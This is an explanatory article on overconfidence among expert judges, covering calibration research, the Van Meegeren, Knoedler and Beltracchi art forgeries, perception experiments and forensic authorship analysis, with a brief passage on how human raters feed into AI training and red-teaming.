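# Overconfidence in human experts who judge AI outputs and their origin

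## What expert judges decide and how their answers are scored

An expert judge is someone chosen to evaluate work because of their training, experience or standing in a field. Museums use expert judges to authenticate paintings, courts use them to identify who wrote a disputed letter, and wine competitions use them to award medals. People who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) now rely on them too. Doctors grade chatbots' medical answers, editors try to tell machine-written prose from human prose, and security specialists look for dangerous behaviour in models before release.

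Experts are overconfident when their stated confidence exceeds their measured accuracy. An expert who is right half the time and reports 50% confidence is inaccurate but not overconfident. A study that doesn't ask experts how sure they are can measure their accuracy but not their overconfidence.

### Three decisions, and what counts as a right answer

A quality judgement is a rating of how good a work is, or a choice of the better of two. An origin judgement is a decision about who or what made a work. Flaw detection means finding a specific error or omission in a work. The three tasks differ a good deal in whether anyone can score the answers.

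The question of who or what made a work has a correct answer, though it isn't always known. A researcher who used a language model to write half the poems in an experiment knows which half. The origin of an old painting is harder to establish. The best evidence is often provenance, the documented history of a work, which can include ownership records, drafts and time-stamped files. Where those records have gaps, the accepted answer may be only the opinion of earlier experts. When experts look for flaws, scoring is straightforward if the researcher planted the errors. For naturally occurring errors, the answer key is only as good as the most careful check so far, and an apparent false alarm may be a real flaw that everyone else missed.

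Most judgments of quality have no answer key. There are exceptions, such as whether computer code runs, but nobody can look up the correct score for an essay. Without a key, researchers measure reliability or consensus instead. Reliability is how closely one judge's repeated verdicts on the same work agree, which some wine researchers have tested by serving a judge the same wine twice. Consensus is how closely different judges' verdicts on the same work agree. Poor reliability limits accuracy, because a judge who gives a wine a gold medal and later gives the same wine nothing must have been wrong at least once. But high reliability and consensus do not guarantee accuracy, since a judge can repeat a mistake and a whole profession can share one.

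Inconsistency alone can measurably reduce experts' accuracy. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a 1970 experiment in which 29 clinicians used personality test profiles to classify patients as psychotic or neurotic. Lewis Goldberg fitted a simple formula to each clinician's past judgments, then compared the formula with the clinician on new cases. The formula was almost always more accurate. Since it only applied the clinician's own habits the same way every time, the plausible explanation is that the clinicians lost accuracy by applying them inconsistently.

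Consensus also plays a part earlier, in deciding who the experts are. Kahneman and Klein note that researchers who study skilled professionals at work most often identify them by asking their peers. This method is reasonable for fire captains, whose colleagues have seen them put out fires, but weaker in fields where colleagues can't see who was right either.

### Why a good eye can still produce mostly wrong rejections

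When there is an answer key, accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. It does not distinguish between two kinds of error. A miss is a fake, AI-made or flawed work that the judge accepts. A false positive is a genuine or sound work that the judge flags, and the false positive rate is the share of genuine or sound works that are flagged. How much each error matters in practice depends on the base rate, which is the share of fake, AI-made or flawed works among everything the judge sees.

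Suppose an expert judges 1,000 works, 50 of which are fake (a base rate of 5%). The expert catches 80% of the fakes and wrongly rejects 10% of the genuine works.

| | Expert rejects | Expert accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Genuine | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the expert's 135 rejections are right, so about 70% are false positives. People often confuse that share with the false positive rate, which is 10% here. Overall accuracy is 89.5%, lower than the 95% a person would score by accepting every work unseen and catching nothing.

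In general, if *b* is the base rate, *h* the share of fakes the expert catches and *f* the false positive rate, the share of rejections that are correct is *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*). If the same expert takes a laboratory test in which half the works are fake, *h* and *f* stay the same and the formula gives 400 correct out of 450 rejections, or 89%. A result from such a test therefore does not apply to a classroom or an auction house where fakes are rare, unless someone recalculates it with the base rate there.

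### Matching confidence to accuracy

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reviewed the early research for the US Department of Defense and gave the standard illustration. If 80% of the statements to which a person assigns 80% confidence prove true, the person is well calibrated. If only 70% do, the person is overconfident, and if 95% do, the person is underconfident.

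The usual experiment offers two answers (absinthe is a liqueur, or a precious stone). The participant picks one and states a confidence between 50%, a pure guess, and 100%. The researcher groups the answers by stated confidence and works out the share right in each group. One way of scoring the whole set, which the meteorologist Allan Murphy developed, takes the average squared gap between confidence and outcome and splits it up:

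average squared error = *c*(1 − *c*) + (1/*N*) Σ *nₜ*(*rₜ* − *cₜ*)² − (1/*N*) Σ *nₜ*(*cₜ* − *c*)²

Here *N* is the number of answers and *c* is the share of all answers that are right. Group *t* contains the *nₜ* answers given with confidence *rₜ*, and *cₜ* is the share of those that are right. The (*rₜ* − *cₜ*)² term measures miscalibration. The (*cₜ* − *c*)² term measures resolution, the ability to be surer of right answers than of wrong ones. Someone who says "70%" about every painting and is right 70% of the time has perfect calibration but no resolution, so their confidence can't help anyone pick out which verdicts to trust.

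Some of the classic experiments asked people to judge origin. Lichtenstein and colleagues report one in which participants decided whether European or Asian children had drawn a set of sketches. Participants got 53% right, barely better than chance, and their confidence bore no relation to their accuracy. In another, participants judged whether a European or an American had written a specimen of handwriting. People who had first studied ten correctly labelled specimens scored 71% and were much better calibrated. People who had studied ten specimens without labels scored 51%, about the same as guessing.

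None of those participants had professional expertise, and the evidence on people who did is mixed. Psychology graduate students answered 50 questions about psychology and 50 about general knowledge. They got 76% right on both sets, and their calibration was no better in their own field. But weather forecasters were quite well calibrated. They had put probabilities on their forecasts daily for years and could see the outcome the next day, though Lichtenstein and colleagues noted that nobody had yet shown that this practice was the cause.

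People are less confident on harder tasks, but their confidence falls less than their accuracy does. Across 16 experiments in the same review, average confidence correlated strongly with average accuracy (0.91), but accuracy ranged from 43% to 92% while confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%.

Calibration is also hard to measure from a small number of judgments. In preliminary simulations, Lichtenstein and colleagues created an imaginary judge who was seriously miscalibrated, saying 80% when the correct figure was 70%, and 20% when it was 35%. On a 100-item test, this judge had up to a 50% chance of looking perfectly calibrated. An expert's judgments of a dozen works therefore provide almost no evidence about that expert's calibration, and most findings on the subject describe groups.

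### Three kinds of overconfidence

Researchers have used "overconfidence" to mean three different things, which Moore and Healy separated in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008). Overestimation is overrating one's own score, as when a student thinks he got five questions out of ten right but got only three. Overplacement is overrating one's rank, as when a student thinks she had the best score in the class but half the class beat her. Overprecision is being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. The standard test for overprecision asks people for a range that has a 90% chance of containing the answer to a question, such as the length of the Nile. Soll, Palley and colleagues note in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions* that such ranges contain the right answer as little as half the time.

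The three do not vary together. Moore and Healy gave 82 participants 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions each and paid them for good scores and for honest predictions. After each quiz, before seeing the answers, participants estimated their own score and the score of a randomly chosen earlier participant.

| Quiz | Average score | Average estimate of own score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
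| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

On hard quizzes, people overrated their scores but still believed they had done worse than others. On easy quizzes, both errors reversed. Moore and Healy suggest that people know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well, so they shift each estimate towards what they expected beforehand, and shift their estimates for others more. Someone who expected a score of five but got one might guess two for herself and three for someone else. By this account, an expert facing a very hard detection task could overrate her own hit rate and still assume that her colleagues are better at it.

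Overprecision did not reverse. Participants were 90.5% confident in their ranges on average, but the ranges contained the true score 73.1% of the time. The gap was largest before the quiz, when 55.1% of ranges contained the true score, and much smaller just after it, when 85.6% did.

Researchers cannot separate overestimation from overprecision by asking an expert "How sure are you about this one?", because being too sure of a single answer is both at once. This complicates nearly everything written about expert judges. Moore and Healy count about 74% of overestimation studies as using this method. To separate the two, a researcher must also ask the expert how many answers in the whole set she thinks she got right.

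### The statistical objection

Some psychologists doubt that apparent overconfidence reflects much bias. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) argued in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* that random error in people's judgements can produce the same pattern without any bias. For example, an expert may have an accurate sense of how certain she is but be a little inconsistent in turning it into a number. Some of the times she says "95%", she will have felt only 85% certain. Fewer than 95% of the answers in that group will be correct, so she will look overconfident. The effect is stronger at the ends of the scale. On a two-choice question so hard that everyone is guessing, accuracy is 50% and the lowest confidence anyone can state is also 50%, so every error in stating confidence counts as overconfidence.

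Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, argued that people who write quizzes favor surprising facts, where sensible rules of thumb fail. Their review compared 95 sets of ordinary quiz questions with 35 sets that researchers had drawn at random from a defined population, such as all the countries of the world. Average confidence was 73% on both, but accuracy was 64% on the ordinary sets and 72% on the random ones, so nearly all the overconfidence disappeared with random sampling. When they also corrected for two statistical distortions in a subset of the random sets from their own laboratory, they could no longer distinguish the tendency of hard questions to produce overconfidence from zero.

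This objection is strong, but it does not explain the whole effect. When Juslin and colleagues compared hard question sets matched for difficulty, overconfidence was 10 percentage points on the ordinary questions and still 5 on the random ones. Harvey (1997), surveying the dispute a few years earlier, also concluded that some overconfidence remains when questions are selected fairly. The review deliberately excluded subjects in which participants had extensive professional experience, so it cannot settle the question for expert judges. The problem of selection still applies to them, however. A test made up of forgeries famous for having fooled people, or of the machine-written passages that passed best as human, will make almost any expert look overconfident and is a poor guide to that expert's judgment in ordinary work.

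### When to trust an expert's intuition

Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgement, while Klein had studied the skill of people such as fireground commanders. They agreed that intuition works by recognition, when something in the situation matches a pattern in memory. Intuition is therefore trustworthy only under two conditions. The environment must contain cues that the expert can observe and that have a stable link to what is true. The expert must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback.

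Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some can spot a dangerous infection before the blood test does. Forecasters of distant political events lack regular cues, and experience does not help them. In settings that the psychologist Robin Hogarth called "wicked", feedback is misleading. His example is an early twentieth-century physician who was good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He felt patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so infected them himself. Feedback can mislead art experts in a similar way. A forgery they accept may hang for years as a genuine work and seem to confirm their judgement, as happened with Han van Meegeren's fake Vermeers.

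Expertise is also uneven, or "fractionated" in Kahneman and Klein's term. An auditor may be excellent on accounts receivable and poor at sensing fraud, and neither the auditor nor the client can easily see where the skill stops. The auditor can't feel the difference because a wrong intuition feels as certain as a right one. Any expert judge should therefore be assessed on whether the works carry dependable cues and whether the judge has regularly found out, soon afterwards, which verdicts were wrong, rather than on how sure the judge sounds. Someone who has read student essays for thirty years meets both conditions for judging essays, but it is much less obvious that she meets them for deciding whether a machine wrote one.

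Even good feedback may leave self-assessment too high. Chess has regular cues and clear feedback, since each player has a public Elo rating computed from their results. *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* covers 3,388 rated tournament players with an average of 18.8 years of experience. They put their own ability 89 points above their ratings, which under the Elo formula means expecting about 63% of the points against an equally rated opponent. Regular cues and good feedback build skill, but researchers still have to measure calibration separately.

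### Where human verdicts enter AI development

Human-feedback training teaches a model to produce outputs that people rate or choose as better. In the common version, the model writes two or more answers to the same request and a person picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. They then adjust the original model so that the reward model scores its answers higher. Nothing in these steps compares the raters' quality judgements with a right answer, so mistakes the raters share can pass into the reward model and then into the original model's training.

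In red-teaming, developers ask a team, which may include outside specialists, to make a system fail or misbehave so that they know its weaknesses before release. The team tries direct requests, disguised requests and other tricks, and records what the system does. Somebody must then decide whether each response counts as a failure and how serious it is. This is easy for a leaked password, but judging whether a page of laboratory instructions would work takes a biologist, who usually has to decide without trying them.

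## How art forgeries passed expert inspection

Museums and dealers have long relied on connoisseurs, experts who attribute a work by eye after years of looking at an artist's pictures. Where provenance was incomplete, a connoisseur's judgement was often the best evidence available, but it could be badly wrong. Between 1937 and 1943, Han van Meegeren (1889–1947), a Dutch painter of modest reputation, sold six of his own biblical scenes as lost works by Johannes Vermeer, and leading authorities on Dutch art endorsed them.

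### Van Meegeren's Vermeers

Van Meegeren began by forging the quiet interiors for which Vermeer is famous, and he already had the art historian Abraham Bredius in mind as a judge. His *Lady and Gentleman at the Spinet* borrowed from Vermeer's *Allegory of Faith*, which Bredius had discovered, and Bredius certified the forgery as a Vermeer. According to the reference site Essential Vermeer, other galleries turned it down despite the certificate. Anyone could compare such an interior with genuine ones in museums.

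He then chose a religious subject, which left experts almost nothing to compare the painting with. Before 1937, scholars knew of only one religious painting by Vermeer, as Studio International (1967) noted, but many expected more to be found. Some thought that Vermeer had visited Italy as a young man and learned from Caravaggio, and Bredius also thought that Italian painting had influenced Vermeer. Others believed that Vermeer had painted a series for the meeting place of a secret religious society. Van Meegeren's *The Supper at Emmaus* fit both theories. He based the composition on Caravaggio and added the blue and yellow harmonies and white jug of Vermeer's mature work.

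The paint was a harder problem. Dealers caught recent fakes with alcohol, which softens oil paint that hasn't fully hardened, a process that takes about fifty years. Van Meegeren mixed his pigments with phenol-formaldehyde resin, an early plastic, and baked the canvas to harden the paint. He used a real seventeenth-century canvas, scraping off most of the original picture but keeping its network of cracks. Then he rolled the finished painting around a cylinder to make more cracks and filled them with ink to imitate dirt.

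Van Meegeren also invented a provenance. In *The Van Meegeren affair*, the art historian Richardson (1950) describes a story about a castle in Holland, a family that had emigrated to the south of France with its pictures, and a woman called Mavroeke who was supposedly in love with him. Time's *Art from a linen closet* gave the public a different account, placing the discovery in a Paris linen closet.

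A lawyer who apparently believed the picture was genuine took it to Bredius in September 1937. Bredius was in his eighties and so influential that people in the art world called him "the Pope". He had some doubts at first, but by November he was writing in the *Burlington Magazine* that the picture was "quite different from all his other paintings and yet every inch a Vermeer". He added that he needed neither the signature nor the characteristic dots of paint on the bread to be convinced. At least five other prominent art historians then accepted his judgement. The apparent consensus added little evidence, because they were following Bredius rather than judging independently.

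Dirk Hannema, the director of the Museum Boijmans in Rotterdam, bought the painting for 520,000 guilders ahead of the Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam. Donors, including Bredius, supplied the money. Five more biblical "Vermeers" followed. The prices below come from Essential Vermeer, whose figures for some sales vary slightly.

| Picture | Sold | Buyer | Price in guilders |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Supper at Emmaus* | 1937 | Museum Boijmans | 520,000 |
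| *Head of Christ* | 1941 | D. G. van Beuningen, shipping magnate | 475,000 |
| *The Last Supper* | 1941 | D. G. van Beuningen | 1,600,000 |
| *The Blessing of Jacob* | 1942 | W. van der Vorm, shipowner | 1,270,000 |
| *Christ with the Adulteress* | 1943 | Hermann Göring | 1,650,000 |
| *The Washing of the Feet* | 1943 | Dutch state, for the Rijksmuseum | 1,300,000 |

Van Meegeren's forgeries got worse as their prices rose. When someone later asked him why he had not tried harder on *The Blessing of Jacob*, he answered that "they sold just the same". The German occupation of the Netherlands helped him, because rich Dutch collectors wanted to keep any Vermeer out of Nazi hands and so had a reason to buy quickly.

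Van Meegeren's own confession, rather than any connoisseur, exposed his forgeries. In May 1945 Allied investigators traced Göring's picture back to him, and the Dutch authorities arrested him for selling a national treasure to the enemy, which could carry the death penalty. After several weeks in custody he said that he had painted it himself, along with the other biblical Vermeers and two pictures in the style of Pieter de Hooch. Almost nobody believed him. He painted another "Vermeer" under guard to demonstrate his method. The chemist Paul Coremans, working with an official commission, found the synthetic resin in the paint, and investigators found a bottle of the same substance in Van Meegeren's studio. A court convicted him in November 1947, and he died the following month.

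Coremans already knew from a confession which pictures to test, and the chemical tests confirmed it. Much later, researchers working with the Museum Boijmans found that the forger had made a simpler mistake. The paint in the *Emmaus* also contained pigments that came into use only in the nineteenth century, according to *New facts on forged Vermeer painting*, published by CODART, the network of curators of Dutch and Flemish art.

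Not everyone accepted the resin evidence. The Belgian art historian Jean de Coen published a book arguing that the *Emmaus* and *The Last Supper* were real Vermeers, though he agreed that three of the others were crude imitations. Van Beuningen, who owned *The Last Supper*, sued Coremans for £500,000, claiming he had devalued it. Van Beuningen died before the trial, and the court ruled for Coremans.

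### Doubts that stayed private

Some people rejected the pictures at the time. Willy Auping, a curator at the Kröller-Müller Museum, wrote in his diary that *The Washing of the Feet* was "bad and crude" and that it was absurd to think Vermeer had painted it. A member of the Rijksmuseum's purchasing committee called it a forgery. The director of Hitler's planned museum in Linz had already refused it, although another expert had authenticated it. Essential Vermeer does not give the director's reasons.

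The Rijksmuseum committee also had a technical opinion from A. M. de Wild, head of conservation at the Mauritshuis museum in The Hague, who examined *The Washing of the Feet* and concluded that it was authentic. Van Meegeren had prepared for this kind of examination by using an old canvas and pigments such as natural ultramarine and lead white. The technical check therefore did not correct the committee's poor stylistic judgement, and the member who had judged the painting correctly failed to persuade the others.

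Doubts that people reported after the confession deserve less weight. One correspondent wrote to The Spectator (1951) that they knew of a partner in an Anglo-American dealership who had turned down the *Emmaus*, and that they had met no painters whom the forgeries fooled. Both claims may be true, but by 1951 nobody had a reason to say they had admired the forgeries. Auping's diary is better evidence because he wrote it while the painting was still displayed as a Vermeer.

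In a 1950 review of Coremans's book, Richardson asked why no expert had disagreed with Bredius in print. He answered that the *Emmaus* was an exceptionally good fake, that it confirmed two theories scholars were fond of, and that Bredius had an unimpeachable reputation. He found it harder to explain why experts had accepted the later pictures, which he called "blatant horrors".

### How each accepted fake helped the next

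In *Languages of Art* (1968), the philosopher Nelson Goodman offered an explanation for how forgeries pass expert inspection. An expert decides whether a new picture is a Vermeer by comparing it with the pictures that scholars already accept as Vermeers. Once a forgery is accepted, it joins this reference set, and the forger can easily paint another picture that resembles the set. Each accepted forgery loosens the standard a little further, so the tenth can be much worse than the first and still pass.

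Experts had particularly few religious Vermeers for comparison. If scholars knew of one before 1937, Van Meegeren had painted up to five of the six pictures closest in subject to *The Washing of the Feet* by the time the Rijksmuseum considered it. The dealer Hoogendijk, whose gallery had handled several of the forgeries, later said, "we all slid downwards – from the Emmaus, from Isaac to the Footwashing". A reviewer in the London Review of Books quotes this remark and agrees that critics judged the later fakes badly because they had accepted the earlier ones.

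Experts also attributed paintings to Vermeer that neither he nor Van Meegeren had painted. In 1935, two years before the *Emmaus* appeared, Hannema organised a Vermeer exhibition in Rotterdam in which six of the fifteen "Vermeers" were not by Vermeer. After the trial, the scholar Arie Bob de Vries cut his Vermeer catalogue from 43 works to 35. Only one of the six biblical forgeries had surfaced when he published the first edition in 1939, so most of the eight works he removed must have been other pictures that he no longer trusted.

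Removing the forgeries also made them look obvious. A critic who knows which pictures are Van Meegeren's can group them, notice the habits they share and see that Vermeer's pictures lack those habits. Goodman made the related point that knowing one of two pictures is a copy changes how a viewer looks, even if she cannot yet see any difference between them, because she now searches for differences and trains her eye to find them (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Goodman's Aesthetics*, 2005).

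The London reviewer claims that even the *Emmaus* would not fool a competent critic today. This is plausible but hard to test, since every competent critic already knows the *Emmaus* is a forgery. People also differ somewhat on what gives the forgeries away. Richardson saw in them late nineteenth-century religious art and the heavy-lidded eyes of Marlene Dietrich. Jonathan Lopez, who wrote a biography of Van Meegeren, sees a Nazi fantasy of Vermeer that looked natural in occupied Europe. They could all be right, but they already knew the paintings were forgeries when they offered these explanations.

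Irvin (2007), in *Forgery and the Corruption of Aesthetic Understanding*, argued that philosophers had misidentified the harm that forgeries do. Alfred Lessing thought a forgery lacks originality for its period. Mark Sagoff thought it belongs to no class of works that critics can properly compare it with. Denis Dutton thought it misrepresents its maker's achievement, as doping misrepresents an athlete's. On all three accounts, the problem lies mainly in the forged work, so a museum could fix it by removing the work from display.

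Irvin's own argument starts from how people learn to judge art. There are no fixed rules, so viewers rely for a while on critics and artists who seem to see more than they do. When a great painter such as Vermeer uses an unfamiliar feature, viewers have good reason to look for its merits. This trust is sensible, but forgers exploit it. Van Meegeren's mannerisms gained Vermeer's prestige, and because he also forged Frans Hals and de Hooch, unrelated painters appeared to share a style. The hollow eyes in the *Emmaus* resembled photographs of 1930s celebrities. Irvin suggests that such features made the picture more attractive to critics of the time, who could not recognise how their own period had shaped their taste. Their mistaken ideas would then affect how they judged genuine works. She therefore wants museums to keep studying exposed fakes, since removing them from view does not correct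 those ideas.

Irvin supports this with the history of one case, not with measurements of anyone's judgement. De Vries's shrinking catalogue is probably the best evidence that the damage went beyond the forgeries. How far the damage spreads must also depend on the work. Some carved heads found in an Italian canal in 1984 were supposedly early works by Amedeo Modigliani, and the London reviewer doubts that their authenticity made any difference to anyone's understanding of him.

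Critics greeted three of those heads as major discoveries. Vera Durbè, the curator who had arranged the canal's dredging, said she was "absolutely sure", and Enzo Carli argued that a fake would look more finished. Three young men with no artistic training then showed on live television how they had made one with a power drill. The art historian Federico Zeri had called the heads "horrors" from early on, and Modigliani's daughter had also rejected them. The experts who were wrong sounded at least as certain as those who were right, so listeners could not have used certainty to tell who was right.

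### Knoedler, Beltracchi and invented owners

Van Meegeren's story about the castle was a minor part of his fraud, but false provenance was much more important in two more recent cases.

M. Knoedler & Co., founded in 1846, was one of the oldest art dealerships in New York. From the 1990s, Glafira Rosales, a little-known Long Island dealer, brought it unrecorded paintings that she attributed to Mark Rothko, Jackson Pollock, Robert Motherwell and other famous Americans. She said they belonged to the heir of a collector who had bought them directly from the artists and wanted to stay anonymous. They were forgeries that Pei-Shen Qian, an immigrant painter, had made at his home in Queens. One of the fake Pollocks was signed "Pollok". Knoedler sold dozens of the paintings for tens of millions of dollars in total.

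The owner's anonymity explained why there were no receipts, and Knoedler's reputation reassured buyers who might otherwise have worried. The gallery also named scholars who had seen the pictures, some of whom later testified that they had never authenticated them. A buyer could easily assume that a scholar who had viewed a work had judged it genuine, and a scholar who kept quiet out of politeness could end up on the list.

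In 2003 the International Foundation for Art Research, a non-profit that investigates attributions, declined to accept one of the Pollocks as genuine. Knoedler refunded the buyer but kept selling pictures from Rosales. Analysts later tested another "Pollock", for which a collector had paid $17 million, and found paint that did not go on sale until after Pollock's death in 1956. Knoedler closed in 2011 amid lawsuits, and Rosales pleaded guilty in 2013. Ann Freedman, who ran the gallery until 2009, has maintained that she believed in the paintings, and prosecutors did not charge her. She had bought some of them herself, which, like Bredius's donation towards the *Emmaus*, is evidence that her belief was sincere but not that her judgement was good.

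The German forger Wolfgang Beltracchi faked the histories of his paintings more carefully. He liked to paint lost works that old exhibition catalogues listed by title but did not picture, so that a record of each work already existed. His wife Helene said she had inherited the paintings from her grandfather, who had supposedly bought them from the Jewish dealer Alfred Flechtheim before the Nazis forced Flechtheim into exile. Beltracchi stuck fake Flechtheim labels on the backs. Helene dressed as her grandmother and posed in front of the forgeries for a photograph that the couple made to look decades old. Werner Spies, a leading authority on the surrealist Max Ernst, endorsed several of the fake Ernsts.

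In 2006 an auction house in Cologne sold a picture attributed to Heinrich Campendonk and dated 1914 for €2.9 million. The buyer had it tested, and the laboratory found titanium white, a pigment that painters did not yet have in 1914. This finding exposed Beltracchi's forgery scheme. He later said he had used a tube labelled as zinc white whose maker had not listed the titanium. A German court sentenced him to six years in prison in 2011.

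The pigment tests gave buyers evidence that did not depend on anyone's taste, reputation or theory. A pigment invented after a picture's supposed date can prove that the picture, or at least that part of its surface, is newer than claimed, but even if every pigment fits the date, the tests can't prove who painted it. De Wild approved *The Washing of the Feet*, a forgery by someone who knew which tests to expect. Beltracchi would probably have chosen a different tube of paint if the label on the one he used had been accurate.

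### Experiments on trained and untrained eyes

These frauds mix weak pictures with strong signs of authority, and historians can only guess how much each contributed. Verpooten and Dewitte (2017), in *The conundrum of modern art*, separated the two in an experiment. They showed people close-up photographic portraits of women. Some were by recognised artists in the collection of New York's Museum of Modern Art (MoMA), and others were plain, expressionless portraits from an earlier study of facial attractiveness. Some pictures in each group carried a MoMA mark.

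Verpooten and Dewitte first studied 151 undergraduates, then compared 106 artists and other art professionals with 87 lay people. The professionals rated the same plain portrait higher when it carried MoMA's mark, but the mark did not sway the lay people. Lay people preferred attractive faces, while professionals preferred less attractive ones. In an interview with Dolan (2017), *Scientist explains prestige-biased learning*, Verpooten said the professionals were no better than the lay people at telling the museum's pictures from the others. Artnet News' *Art Experts Easily Tricked by Prestige, Study Claims* reports that they were more likely to label a genuine MoMA work as fake than to catch one of the fakes.

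Marion Maneker of the Art Market Monitor objected that the experiment does not measure the detection of fakes, and this is largely right. Nobody had made the plain portraits to imitate a particular artist, and MoMA owns many works that do not display obvious skill. An expert might fail this test and still be excellent at judging Rembrandts. The result for the museum mark is more useful, because it concerns judgements of quality and only the mark changed, not the picture. The professionals had reason to use the mark, since MoMA's curators have usually thought hard about what they buy. Their choice therefore carries information, as Irvin says trust in good judges does. But anyone who can counterfeit the mark can sway the experts who rely on it, and a gallery's name or an old label can have the same effect.

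Fenna Poletiek and Kerwin Olfers, psychologists at Leiden University, tested whether people without art education could learn a painter's style just by looking. They describe the experiment in CODART's *Authentication by the Crowd* (2016). Their 23 participants, aged 22 on average, looked at 50 landscapes by the seventeenth-century Dutch painter Jan van Goyen. They then saw 50 new landscapes in random order, half of them by Van Goyen, and said whether each was by the same artist as the first 50. Poletiek and Olfers told them to follow their first hunch.

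Participants were right 56.4% of the time, slightly better than guessing. The experimenters admit in the Leiden Psychology Blog's *Art Authentication by the Crowd* that they could not tell the pictures apart at all. Participants accepted 58% of the real Van Goyens and about 43% of the pictures by or in the manner of other painters, if the published figures are read in the way that fits the total score. They accepted pictures "in the manner of Van Goyen" by unknown artists as often as the real ones, at 58%. The participants had learned something about the style, but it did not help them with close imitations, which are what a forger supplies.

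Poletiek and Olfers compare this with how children learn grammar, by exposure and without being able to state the rules. Similar learning in connoisseurs would explain why many of them recognise an inauthentic picture at once but struggle to say why. It would also make Goodman's point more worrying. Participants learned from whatever pictures the experimenters labelled as Van Goyens, and the labels came from art historians' attributions. If ten of the 50 had been forgeries, participants would have learned the forger's style too, and the experimenters might have marked them correct for recognising it.

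The researchers suggest that large crowds could help with disputed attributions, since averaging thousands of answers cancels out individual errors. They add that the crowd's verdict on a disputed picture should count for little unless the crowd has also done well on pictures with settled attributions. But averaging doesn't remove an error that most people share, and a good imitation produces that kind of error. Neither experiment reported how confident participants were, so neither can show overconfidence.

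### The case for connoisseurs

Connoisseurs can fairly reply that their ordinary work gets no publicity. Jane Kallir, who compiled the standard catalogue of the Austrian artist Egon Schiele, has described rejecting most of the works that people submit to her as Schieles. If most of those rejections are right, the fakes that reach auction are the few that experts failed to catch, and judging experts by those fakes alone understates their accuracy.

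Her account suggests that specialists do not accept everything with a plausible story, but it does not establish how they perform on difficult cases. Many of the rejected works are probably crude, and an expert who can spot a crude copy may still miss a clever forgery. Also, when most submissions are fake, someone who rejected every one would usually be right.

The famous scandals contain better evidence. Auping, Zeri and the committee member at the Rijksmuseum judged correctly without laboratory tests, and specialists declined to accept the Knoedler Pollock years before the pigment tests that led to the gallery's collapse. In each case the people with money or authority preferred a more welcome opinion. A museum director who says that "the experts" approved a painting may mean only that he found an expert who did. The London reviewer compares such episodes to police misconduct, arguing that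 a few incompetent officers do not show that society can do without the police. The comparison seems reasonable, although complaints against the police can be counted and there is no similar count for art experts.

Connoisseurs also fail to recognise genuine works, a mistake that embarrasses them less than accepting fakes. In 2015 an auction house in New Jersey estimated a small painting at about $700. Dealers recognised it as a lost Rembrandt, and it sold for around $1 million. Hannema, who had bought the *Emmaus*, spent his last years insisting that he owned a van Gogh. Other experts scoffed, understandably given his record, but specialists authenticated the picture about 25 years after his death. An expert who reacts to a scandal by rejecting anything doubtful will accept fewer fakes but also reject more genuine works, whose owners may never learn of the mistake.

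### Why famous cases give no error rate

To calculate how often experts accept fakes, a researcher needs to know how many fakes they accepted and how many they examined. Scandals reveal some of the accepted fakes but almost none of the rejected ones. Suppose ten forgeries of one painter's work come to light after experts have approved them. The newspaper coverage would be the same whether the experts had examined 20 forgeries and missed half, or examined 1,000, missed 1% and quietly turned down the rest.

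The count of accepted fakes is also incomplete, because it includes only those later exposed. Exposure often depends on luck. Van Meegeren confessed because one of his pictures had gone to Göring and he faced a possible death sentence for it. He told a reporter that if he died in jail, people would forget the affair and his paintings would "become original Vermeers once more". He never admitted to any fakes made before 1937, but Lopez's biography describes him as a forger for nearly his whole adult life. The German court convicted Beltracchi over 14 works, yet he has admitted to forging hundreds, and many of these may still hang under other artists' names. The London reviewer mentions guesses, which nobody can check, that private American collections alone hold more than 3,000 fake Modiglianis.

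Genuine works that experts wrongly rejected are even harder to count. A rejected original loses most of its value and may end up in an attic, where scholars have no reason to re-examine it. The artist is usually dead and can't correct the mistake, as a living forger can by confessing.

The same gap limits what we can say about experts' confidence. Historians repeat Bredius's praise of the *Emmaus* because it turned out to be wrong. He and his colleagues presumably wrote just as confidently about many paintings they attributed correctly, but few people quote those articles.

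## How reliable authorship analysis is in forensic work

Forensic linguists try to establish who wrote ransom notes, disputed wills, threatening letters and confessions. Their error rates should be easier to measure than those of art experts, because a researcher can collect texts whose authors are known, hide the names and count the mistakes. Few researchers have done this with texts like those in real cases. In the tests that exist, error rates vary widely with the amount and kind of text the analyst has.

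### Attribution, verification and two kinds of expert

Attribution means deciding which of several candidates wrote a text, and verification means deciding whether a single suspect wrote it. Verification is harder because the analyst has to decide how much difference between the text and the suspect's known writing is too much, and Grant points out in *The Idea of Progress in Forensic Authorship Analysis* (2022) that there is no well-defined threshold for this. An analyst choosing between two candidates can instead concentrate on the habits that separate them. But attribution produces a best match even when the real author is not on the list, so whoever draws up the list, usually the police, needs good evidence that it is complete.

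Some experts judge authorship by close reading. Selznick, in *Forensic Linguistics* (2024), gives the example of a ransom note from the Lindbergh baby kidnapping. The writer put the dollar sign after the amount and wrote "Mony", "anyding" and "gut", which suggests a German speaker. But the writer spelled "indication" and "signature" correctly while getting "ready" and "where" wrong, so the mistakes might be deliberate. Selznick thinks that if this had been the only note, linguists hired by opposing sides could easily have reached opposite conclusions.

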